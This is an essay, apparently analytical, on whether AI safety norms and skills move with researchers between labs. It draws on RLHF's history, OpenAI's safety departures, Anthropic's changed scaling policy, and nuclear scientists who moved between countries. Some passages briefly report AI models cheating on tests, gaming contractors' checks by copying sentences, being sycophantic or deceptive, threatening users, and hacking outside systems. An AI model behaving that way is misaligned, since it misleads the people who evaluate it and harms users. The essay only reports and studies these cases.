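Even Anthropic, the first lab to publish a framework, gave up its strictest promise within two and a half years. Its 2023 policy required it to pause training more powerful models if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the ..." (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

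An Anthropic executive gave competition as part of the reason for easing the company's safety restrictions. He told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats the remark. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. A separate appendix covers commitments relating to competitors.

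Anthropic dropped its pause rule while its founders were still in charge and its staff retention was better than that of its main rivals. This is a problem for the hopeful argument that people carry norms with them, because these people stayed and competition changed what they thought was reasonable. A researcher who left Anthropic in 2024 to persuade another lab to adopt the pause rule would have been promoting a rule that Anthropic was about to drop.

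The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, and accused the companies of "moving goalposts". In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under such a clause, one lab's weak safeguards can lead another to lower its standards even if no researchers move between them.

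It seems too strong to conclude, as some critics do, that such promises were never worth anything. The labs still test for the dangers their frameworks describe, and Anthropic now promises more reporting than it did in 2023. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them no longer trust any lab's. The promises that survived do little to slow the labs down, while the promise to pause, which would have slowed them a lot, is also the one that would matter most in a close race.

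### Lawyers, financial advisers and surgeons

With so few frontier labs to compare, other professions offer better evidence on whether norms and skills move at all.

New firms seem to inherit norms from the firms their founders worked for. Damon Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, studied law firms and lawyers in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. Founders from firms where women had long held senior positions were more likely to promote women to prominent positions than founders from firms where women had mostly held junior ones. Promotion habits are similar to safety norms in that they concern what people in an organisation consider normal, and few firms would have written them down. The founders also had full authority over whom they promoted.

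But lawyers may have chosen their first firm because they already shared its attitudes. If so, they would have run their own firms the same way wherever they had trained. AI researchers also choose their labs, and people who join Anthropic were often worried about AI before joining.

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) avoids this problem by studying misconduct among American financial advisers whose firms merged. A merger gives advisers new co-workers whom they didn't choose, and who differ from branch to branch. The study compared branches of the same merging firm, so a change in the firm's policy couldn't explain the result. Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct if their new co-workers had a record of it, and the effect was stronger between people of similar backgrounds.

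In a Harvard Business Review article the same year, Dimmock and Gerken estimated that a new co-worker with a record of misconduct raises an adviser's own chance of misconduct by 37%, for example from 1% a year to about 1.4%. They also estimated that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through its influence on colleagues.

The best causal evidence that standards of conduct pass between co-workers comes from fraud by financial advisers. Dimmock and Gerken think that people learn bad behaviour from colleagues more easily than good. That is plausible for AI labs, where skipping a test saves time. If so, hiring from a careless lab could do more harm than hiring from a careful one does good, and a lot of movement in both directions could lower standards overall. Fraud is an imperfect comparison, though, because an adviser profits personally from cheating a client, while a researcher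 who lets a dangerous model through may gain very little.

Skill, as distinct from conduct, can depend heavily on the workplace. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) examined 38,577 heart bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. Many of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital at the same time. When a surgeon had recently done more operations at a hospital, a smaller share of her patients there died, after adjusting for how ill they were. Her extra operations at one hospital made no significant difference to her patients' death rate at another.

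Because the study compares the same surgeon in two places, differences in talent can't explain the result. The most likely reason is that she had learned to work with a particular team and its equipment. An AI safety tester who changes labs also leaves familiar tools and colleagues behind, so she may be noticeably less effective in her first months. But the study measures the benefit of recent practice among surgeons who could all do a bypass when they arrived at a new hospital. A lab with nobody who can test for dangerous capabilities would gain a great deal from its first competent tester.

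### What the old lab loses

Moves can also weaken the firm that people leave. In an earlier study of the same law firms, *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), Phillips found that the more people and routines a new firm took from its parent, the more likely the new firm was to survive and the less likely the parent was to.

OpenAI is the clearest example among AI labs. In 2024 nearly half of its staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said that the group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16, and that people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than acting together. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on ways to control AI more capable than people. Both resigned in May,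 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The team lacked both the influence and the budget that the hopeful argument requires. OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported after the resignations that the team never received it.

Several of those who left, including Leike and co-founder John Schulman, joined Anthropic, though Schulman stayed for only about six months. Anthropic was probably the lab that needed their know-how least, so these moves did little to spread safety skills to labs that lacked them. Whether it is better for safety researchers to gather in one place is a separate question.

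OpenAI's safety record afterwards was mixed. The company set up a safety committee and said it was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems". In October 2024 it dissolved another team, which advised on readiness for AGI, when the team's head left. Yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Its models also cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. A rich company can apparently replace technical safety skill within two years.

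Influence may be harder to replace. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So OpenAI still employed people who could see the danger but couldn't get executives to act on it. If Leike and the others had stayed, they might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

The researchers who left might also have been ignored had they stayed. Kokotajlo said the people most focused on safety were already being "increasingly marginalized", and that for him the turning point came in November 2023, when safety-minded directors lost their seats after trying to remove Sam Altman. On his account, the researchers left because the norms had already weakened. If so, OpenAI lost less than a count of the departures would indicate, because those researchers had already lost most of their influence.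 His account is one-sided, as he admits he couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but it fits the timing.

### When AI systems can do safety research

Safety know-how could also spread without researchers changing labs if AI systems acquire it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, described a test of this at Anthropic in August 2026. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

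If the same holds for frontier models, a lab with no safety specialists could pay to use AI agents for much of the work it would otherwise have to hire specialists to do. But these failures were "well-characterized", meaning that people had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it. An agent can try hundreds of fixes against a clear score, but nobody has such a score for a danger that researchers haven't recognised yet.

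AI systems have been much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, which asks a model to choose the better of two research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs a guesser would reach 60% about one time in 25, so it isn't certain that the best model had any real judgement at all. (Experts who agree only 77% of the time don't set a very clear standard either.)

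Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, scored below chance. For now, a lab that wants good safety research still has to hire people who can tell which problems matter. It could give AI agents more of the work on known problems, if its managers are willing to hold back a model when the agents find something wrong.

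## What does the spread of RLHF show?

RLHF is the best-documented case of a safety technique that spread across labs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it because they wanted AI systems to do what people intend. Several of them took it with them when they changed jobs, and within about six years nearly every leading chatbot used it. It also made language models much easier to sell, so people who worry about catastrophic risk still disagree about whether developing it did more good than harm.

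### How RLHF works

A language model is first trained to predict text. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, though, and RLHF uses those judgments to train the model.

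Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
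3. The language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training software made high-scoring answers more likely.

Only the differences between scores matter, as with chess ratings. If r is the score, the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Training makes the following loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

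loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain. Answer A gives the steps, answer B gives a short history of wine, and a contractor prefers A. Early in training, the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2 (these scores are invented). A's score minus B's is −1, so the model gives A only a 27% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the difference grows to 3, the chance is 95% and the loss is 0.05, so this pair has little further effect on training.

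The reward model has only seen the kind of answer that contractors ranked. If the language model chases high scores without limit, it will find strange text that scores well and that no person would like. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r(answer) − β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)).

Here π is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Take β = 0.1. If training has made answer A 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.3 and A's score of 1.2 falls to 0.9. Now suppose the model discovers that a string of compliments scores 2.0, but it has to make that string a trillion times as likely as before. The penalty is then about 2.8, and the final score of −0.8 is far below A's. (A trillion is less extreme than it sounds, because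 the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words.)

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues first made RLHF work with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

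The idea came from universities. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as academic papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to scale it up. The team included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. So nobody had to change jobs for the idea to reach the labs, because it was in published papers, and two labs had the working method from the start because they had developed it together.

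Christiano wanted to try language models next, but a prototype in 2017 did not look promising. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and built a larger team to try again. The result was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which used 5,000 human comparisons to teach a version of GPT-2 to write in a chosen style. People preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

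RLHF worked less well for summaries. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and contractors liked this. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some contractors looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy, and that the model had learned to pass this check instead of summarising. RLHF trains a model to produce what people approve of, and its main weakness is that people can approve of the wrong thing. The copied summaries were an early and harmless example.

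In its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the team dealt with this largely by managing the contractors better. The researchers trained them in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Contractors then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation.

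The formula for the reward model had barely changed between the two papers. Much of what the team had learned was how to get reliable judgements from people, a practical skill that researchers take with them to a new employer. But OpenAI also published much of this knowledge, along with 64,832 comparisons that anyone could use.

By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had paying customers. Its contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which contained far more knowledge but often failed to do what the user had asked. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where the answer should have come from a text supplied by the user.

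(One might suspect that the contractors simply liked a model trained on their own taste. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often.)

RLHF and the imitation stage together improved instruction-following more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. This work by OpenAI's alignment team brought a very large commercial gain and a smaller gain for safety. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful, and the paper leaves the harder choice to future work.

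### The labs that had RLHF before ChatGPT

Some of the people behind these papers had left OpenAI by then. The table lists seven researchers who worked on RLHF and changed employers.

| Researcher | RLHF work | Moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI's papers from 2017 to InstructGPT | OpenAI to the non-profit Alignment Research Center, 2021 |
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, then Anthropic's assistant | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2021 |
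| Tom Brown | 2017 and 2019 papers, then Anthropic's assistant | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2021 |
| Amanda Askell | InstructGPT, then Anthropic's assistant | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2021 |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 paper, then DeepMind's Sparrow | OpenAI to DeepMind, 2019 |
| Jan Leike | 2017 paper, then InstructGPT | DeepMind to OpenAI, 2021, then Anthropic, 2024 |
| John Schulman | InstructGPT and ChatGPT | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 |

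Five of the seven went to Anthropic, so their moves concentrated RLHF expertise in one lab at least as much as they spread it. OpenAI still finished InstructGPT after Irving, Amodei and Christiano had left, with Leike as one of the two team leads.

Anthropic is the clearest case of researchers taking the method with them when they changed labs. A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's own assistant. Amodei, Brown and Askell were co-authors, but the paper's first three authors had not appeared on any of OpenAI's RLHF papers, so they had learned the method either from their new colleagues or from reading. Anthropic also changed OpenAI's method by skipping the stage in which the model imitates contractors and by retraining the model on fresh feedback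 about once a week.

Anthropic also trained separately for harmlessness, which OpenAI had put off. Contractors tried to get the model to help with things like a bank robbery, and Bai and colleagues used the results to train it to refuse. They found that training for helpfulness alone made it much easier to get harmful answers from a model. A lab that adopts RLHF without caring about harm could therefore make its model more useful to criminals.

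Bai and colleagues' other main finding was that RLHF made small models worse at standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. They concluded that there was little reason to release a model without it. After that, a company could adopt RLHF even if it didn't care about safety.

DeepMind published its version in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot called Sparrow that was trained to follow 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice or making threats. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Irving was the last author, usually the senior researcher.

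It is impossible to say how much of Sparrow was due to Irving's move. DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper, and Glaese and colleagues also took things from their rivals' publications, including OpenAI's cycle of repeated data collection and Anthropic's division of good behaviour into helpful, honest and harmless. So movers, papers and DeepMind's own earlier work all contributed. (The traffic later went the other way too, when Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese, the first two authors, joined OpenAI.)

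### How everyone else got it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had built the chatbot with its own methods and mostly its own staff, so neither researchers' moves between labs nor rivals' papers explain much about how it was built. But the release changed how RLHF spread, because companies that had seen little use for RLHF now needed a chatbot.

Meta published *Llama 2* (2023) less than eight months later. Meta had collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, since instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe. It had also learned that the reward model soon loses accuracy unless contractors keep judging the newest version of the chatbot. None of the seven researchers in the table worked on *Llama 2*. Meta may have learned things informally or from less prominent hires, but a rich lab with good engineers seems to have needed little beyond published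 papers and a strong reason to start.

This gives a rough limit on how much time the movers saved Anthropic. Its assistant came fifteen months before Llama 2, but for more than half of that time Meta's leaders weren't trying very hard. Once they were, Meta took less than eight months. A mover's know-how probably saved a well-funded lab less time than that. RLHF appears to have been easier to learn from papers, data and code than Collins's laser was, although the labs didn't publish everything. Almost a year after ChatGPT, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that very few reward models, evaluations or descriptions of training methods were public.

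Researchers outside the labs reduced the computation the method needs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), from Stanford, showed how to train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or trial and error. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), from a team mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, used Meta's Llama 2 and about 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic had released. The team could therefore work on reward models without hiring anyone from an American lab. Anthropic had published the data hoping to help people who work on safe and beneficial AI, but it couldn't choose who downloaded it.

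Labs still use human preferences, but alongside other sources of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT came out, treats RLHF as one of a family of methods for learning from preferences. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had already replaced people's judgements of harmlessness with those of an AI model. Much recent training relies instead on tasks that can be checked automatically. Even a researcher who knew everything about RLHF in 2022 would have much to learn about current methods.

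### The dispute over ChatGPT

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged the company's two AI laboratories. According to Hao's history of OpenAI, Meta then put its full resources into the race, and Chinese companies and investors began seriously funding giant models only after seeing ChatGPT succeed. If RLHF made ChatGPT possible, then a safety technique helped start the race that safety researchers feared.

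Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after the release. He argues that RLHF is beneficial because more ambitious safety methods, such as debate and amplification, build on it. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges the winner. In amplification, people use AI helpers to judge work too hard for them to judge alone. Both methods need a way to train a model on scarce human judgements. He writes that before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so somebody had to show that it could be done.

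On the downsides, he thinks imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it was profitable. He also argues that if safety researchers had held it back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more sudden once they realized what it could do. He puts himself among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and guesses that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

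Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT should count as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. He pointed out that a long time had passed since GPT-3, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic, because many of its staff were the same people. (Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

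Christiano first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka were counting different things. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, including spending inside large companies, so $10 billion would be a rise of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted a rise of that size and guessed that it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

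Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers. If progress were exactly proportional to spending, spending 2% more for a year would add about one week of progress, and 5% more would add about two and a half weeks. Diminishing returns would lower these figures. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go much more directly towards advanced AI than most AI spending does, and because he saw some chance of a far larger effect on the race.

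Two people who strongly disagreed about whether the work was wise gave estimates of one to two weeks and two to four months. Both estimates seem small, but both people also said that weeks might be the wrong measure, and that ChatGPT may have mattered more because it brought new competitors into the field. That seems right, since by 2023 Google and Meta, which had far more money than OpenAI, were competing seriously.

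#### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF?

Christiano thought the main causes were that anyone could use ChatGPT easily, that the underlying model was much better than GPT-3, and that the public hadn't noticed how good such models had become. OpenAI's data suggest that RLHF mattered more than he thought. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 73% of the time, people preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only to imitate contractors. But by 2022 OpenAI had a stronger form of imitation, in which a model learned from its own best-rated answers. Christiano had seen only modest differences between that model and its successor trained with RLHF, so the fairest comparison would support his view more.

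Avoiding very bad answers may also matter more to a company than average quality. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, and Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't fit to sell. He was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others thought Microsoft had done the training badly. But if he is right, the same part of RLHF made products both safe and profitable, so no lab could have had one benefit without the other.

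#### Would somebody else have done it?

Habryka's claim that no other capabilities lab had an RLHF system is not quite true, since DeepMind published Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. But Sparrow doesn't settle much, because Habryka asked for an example independent of Christiano's circle, and Irving helped lead the Sparrow work and DeepMind had been involved in RLHF since 2017.

In the same year as OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models, a separate academic group also trained a summariser against a reward learned from human ratings, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge. Google's chatbot LaMDA learned from people's ratings of its answers without any reinforcement learning. So other people could clearly come up with the idea, and a large company had found a different way to use human feedback. However, neither group built something like ChatGPT, and nobody knows how soon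 another lab would have.

Several labs had such a chatbot and kept it private, which may be the most informative fact about the spread of RLHF. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. DeepMind hadn't released Sparrow either. So at least three labs could have started the rush in the autumn of 2022, and OpenAI's managers decided to go first. They might have had nothing worth releasing that year without RLHF, but having it didn't force them to release a chatbot.

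This suggests that RLHF made a popular chatbot arrive some months earlier, perhaps a year or more, and that OpenAI's decision to release one sped things up at least as much. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers can likewise take credit only for bringing its benefits sooner. Christiano accepts this and replies that doing things sooner matters. But he concedes that the methods he wanted to build on RLHF mostly didn't work even with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected them to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they needed, so waiting would have set his team back less than he thought at the time.

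### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, makes a broader accusation in a later essay. Ellen concludes that eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic acted in effect as "moderate accelerationists". Ellen calls the essay "not a balanced analysis" and says it leaves out other good things these people have done.

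The charge is mainly that Amodei's team scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and RLHF is only a small part of it. According to Hao, whose account Ellen relies on, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues argued for smaller steps. Amodei, Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who all later helped found Anthropic, also co-wrote the paper on scaling laws. RLHF then made the resulting models seem safe enough to sell.

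Ellen also objects to what they did next. They started a competitor, Anthropic, and raised money from people worried about safety. In 2023 they told investors they planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and they later lobbied against parts of a California safety bill. Ellen sees a pattern that began with DeepMind and OpenAI, in which founders win the safety community's support and then race. But Ellen grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases, and that the early features it launched first were not major advances.

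Ellen says that others would not have scaled up language models anyway, and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The evidence for this is better than for most such claims, since Google had the money and know-how but held back until ChatGPT came out. But Alec Radford started the GPT series for reasons unrelated to safety, and Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman also wanted to scale it up. If Amodei had refused, OpenAI might have moved more slowly, but it is hard to believe that it would have stopped.

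Ellen argues that safety researchers deserve little credit for using RLHF to make chatbots behave, because any company with a chatbot would have trained it to behave for the sake of customers and regulators. But if that is true, companies would also have made their chatbots pleasant enough to sell without the researchers' help, so the researchers deserve little blame for that either.

Christiano partly agrees with Ellen. In the discussion of his essay, he says the big argument for harm comes from safety-minded people helping to train language models, not from RLHF. But the two are connected, because Amodei wanted stronger language models partly so that people could give them feedback. RLHF may therefore have sped up AI more by giving safety researchers a reason to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 than by improving ChatGPT.

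Most of this happened before anyone left OpenAI, so it counts against what these researchers did there more than against their move. Until ChatGPT appeared, the move put RLHF into a lab that kept its chatbot private. Afterwards, it meant one more strong competitor, which had known how to build a chatbot since before the rush began.

### Safety techniques that don't help sales

Researchers who moved between labs mattered most to the spread of RLHF when few companies wanted it. Before ChatGPT, Anthropic and DeepMind were the only other labs that had used the whole method in a chatbot, and both employed veterans of OpenAI's RLHF work. But both labs already had many safety researchers. Less cautious companies adopted the method to compete with ChatGPT, drawing on published papers and free data. Researchers who want to make a careless lab safer may therefore achieve little by bringing it a technique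 that also improves its products, because the lab would soon have adopted the technique anyway. Bringing it sooner also helps the lab compete.

The spread of harmlessness training doesn't show how a technique spreads if it makes models safer but does nothing for sales. This training spread from Anthropic and DeepMind to Meta, even though it makes a model refuse some requests and can make it less helpful. But a company also has commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from explaining how to make bombs, so we can't tell whether the motive was safety or sales. The spread of harmlessness training is also little evidence of how labs would treat precautions that customers never see, such as weeks of extra testing for rarer dangers before a release.

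Debate is a closer comparison, since Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in 2018 and published it as openly as RLHF. Irving was still interested in it when he moved to DeepMind, where Glaese and colleagues named it as a possible next step for Sparrow. The same people carried both ideas between the same labs, yet debate hasn't become a standard part of how companies train chatbots. That might be because it had no commercial value, or because it didn't work well on the models of the time. RLHF worked and made money, while debate did neither for years, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly labs would adopt a technique that works but isn't profitable.

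## What happened when weapons scientists moved between countries?

AI labs are too young to show what happens when experts move between rivals over several decades. Nuclear weapons and missile programmes have a much longer history, and historians have used archives and interviewed many of the people involved. The scientists who moved were most useful to states that already had good engineers, plenty of money and a government that badly wanted the weapon. Estimates of how much time these scientists saved are rare and rough, ranging from months to several years.

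### Los Alamos, Britain and Klaus Fuchs

The United States built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 in the Manhattan Project, and designed them at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. More than twenty British scientists worked there, and they taught the Americans a good deal. MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines* how work on one hard problem had become too formal and mathematical, and how the physicist Geoffrey Taylor, who had long experience of similar problems, supplied the missing intuition.

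An American law ended the collaboration with Britain in 1946, and the next year Britain began copying the American bomb on its own. Its scientists had been required to leave their papers at Los Alamos, so they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They needed five years, two more than the Americans had taken. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them had worked on every part of the project, and they often didn't know how to make what they could describe. In 1944 planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for all of Britain's atomic research. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

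Britain had very few documents from the Manhattan Project, but it had people who had worked there, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British mission. Fuchs worked on Britain's bomb in person until his arrest in 1950. He had also given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb, and his spying made him more useful to Britain because it had given him a reason to remember everything. The Soviet Union had documents, but according to MacKenzie, nobody from the Manhattan Project ever joined its bomb effort.

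| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Designers with experience at Los Alamos | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Britain, with its Los Alamos veterans, took a year longer to build an atomic bomb than the Soviet Union and as long as France. This suggests that priority and resources mattered more than having experienced people, though it doesn't show that the veterans were useless. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff for the project, whereas Stalin told his scientists to spare no expense. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*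 (2018) that by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in some way, most of them in mining and construction.

Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" off the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet designers, later said that his team still had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. According to MacKenzie, Fuchs's material gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

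Others besides Fuchs contributed to this. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) names another source, Oscar Seborer. *Notes on Dark Sun* recounts that a physicist who joined the Soviet department for atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes.

American forecasts give another rough measure of the time saved. In 1946 a group of physicists expected a Soviet bomb in about five years, or around 1951, two years after the actual test. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviet bomb took until 1970. The forecasters didn't know about most of the spying, but they also underestimated how much the Soviet Union would spend and how much uranium it would find.

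Captured uranium may have helped the Soviet bomb project more than spies did. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. A search team in Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Oleynikov (2000) estimates that all German resources together saved up to five years. Oleynikov, who works at a Russian nuclear centre, argues against the official Russian view that the German contribution was insignificant. The five-year figure is probably too high, because it seems to depend on an American intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would need ten years.

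These savings can't be added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs four years to produce the nuclear material and three years to design the bomb, and works on both at once. Stolen plans that cut the design work to one year wouldn't bring the first test forward, because the state would still have to wait four years for the material. A shipment of uranium that cut that wait to three years would bring the test forward by a year. How much time an expert saves therefore depends on whether she speeds up the slowest task.

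### Gernot Zippe and the centrifuge

The Soviet Union also took about 200 German specialists for its atomic project. They worked mainly on producing uranium and enriching it, which means raising the share of the kind that bombs and most reactors need. They didn't design the bomb, because the Soviet leadership had American plans and trusted those plans. In Oleynikov's words, the Germans were "on tap, not on top". Some of their ideas failed, including a reactor concept that the project's leaders had considered very important.

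Weapons scientists who moved between countries made their most lasting contribution to the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Manhattan Project had given all its centrifuge work to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, and abandoned the method in 1944 when his machines proved unreliable. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises research by R. Scott Kemp, who found that Beams had missed a few engineering solutions, most of them decades old, and that materials and manufacturing had not been the obstacle. A country that relies on one expert for a method may abandon it because that expert got stuck.

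Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist and prisoner of war, joined a Soviet centrifuge group in 1946. Max Steenbeck, a German, led the group and worked out the theory, while Zippe ran the experiments. In March 1948 Moscow gave the group a month to show that the method worked, and the group did so with eleven days to spare. The Soviet Union let Zippe go in 1956 but didn't let him take any notes. "I had it in my head," he recalled in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he was astonished to find how far behind the West was.

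In 1958 Zippe went to Beams's university and rebuilt the machine there. Time's *Atoms at Retail* reports that by 1960 he was working with the German company Degussa. This is one of the clearest historical cases of one person carrying a technology across a border. The Americans had the country's leading centrifuge expert, a good laboratory and years of experience, but Zippe gave them within about two years what they had failed to find themselves.

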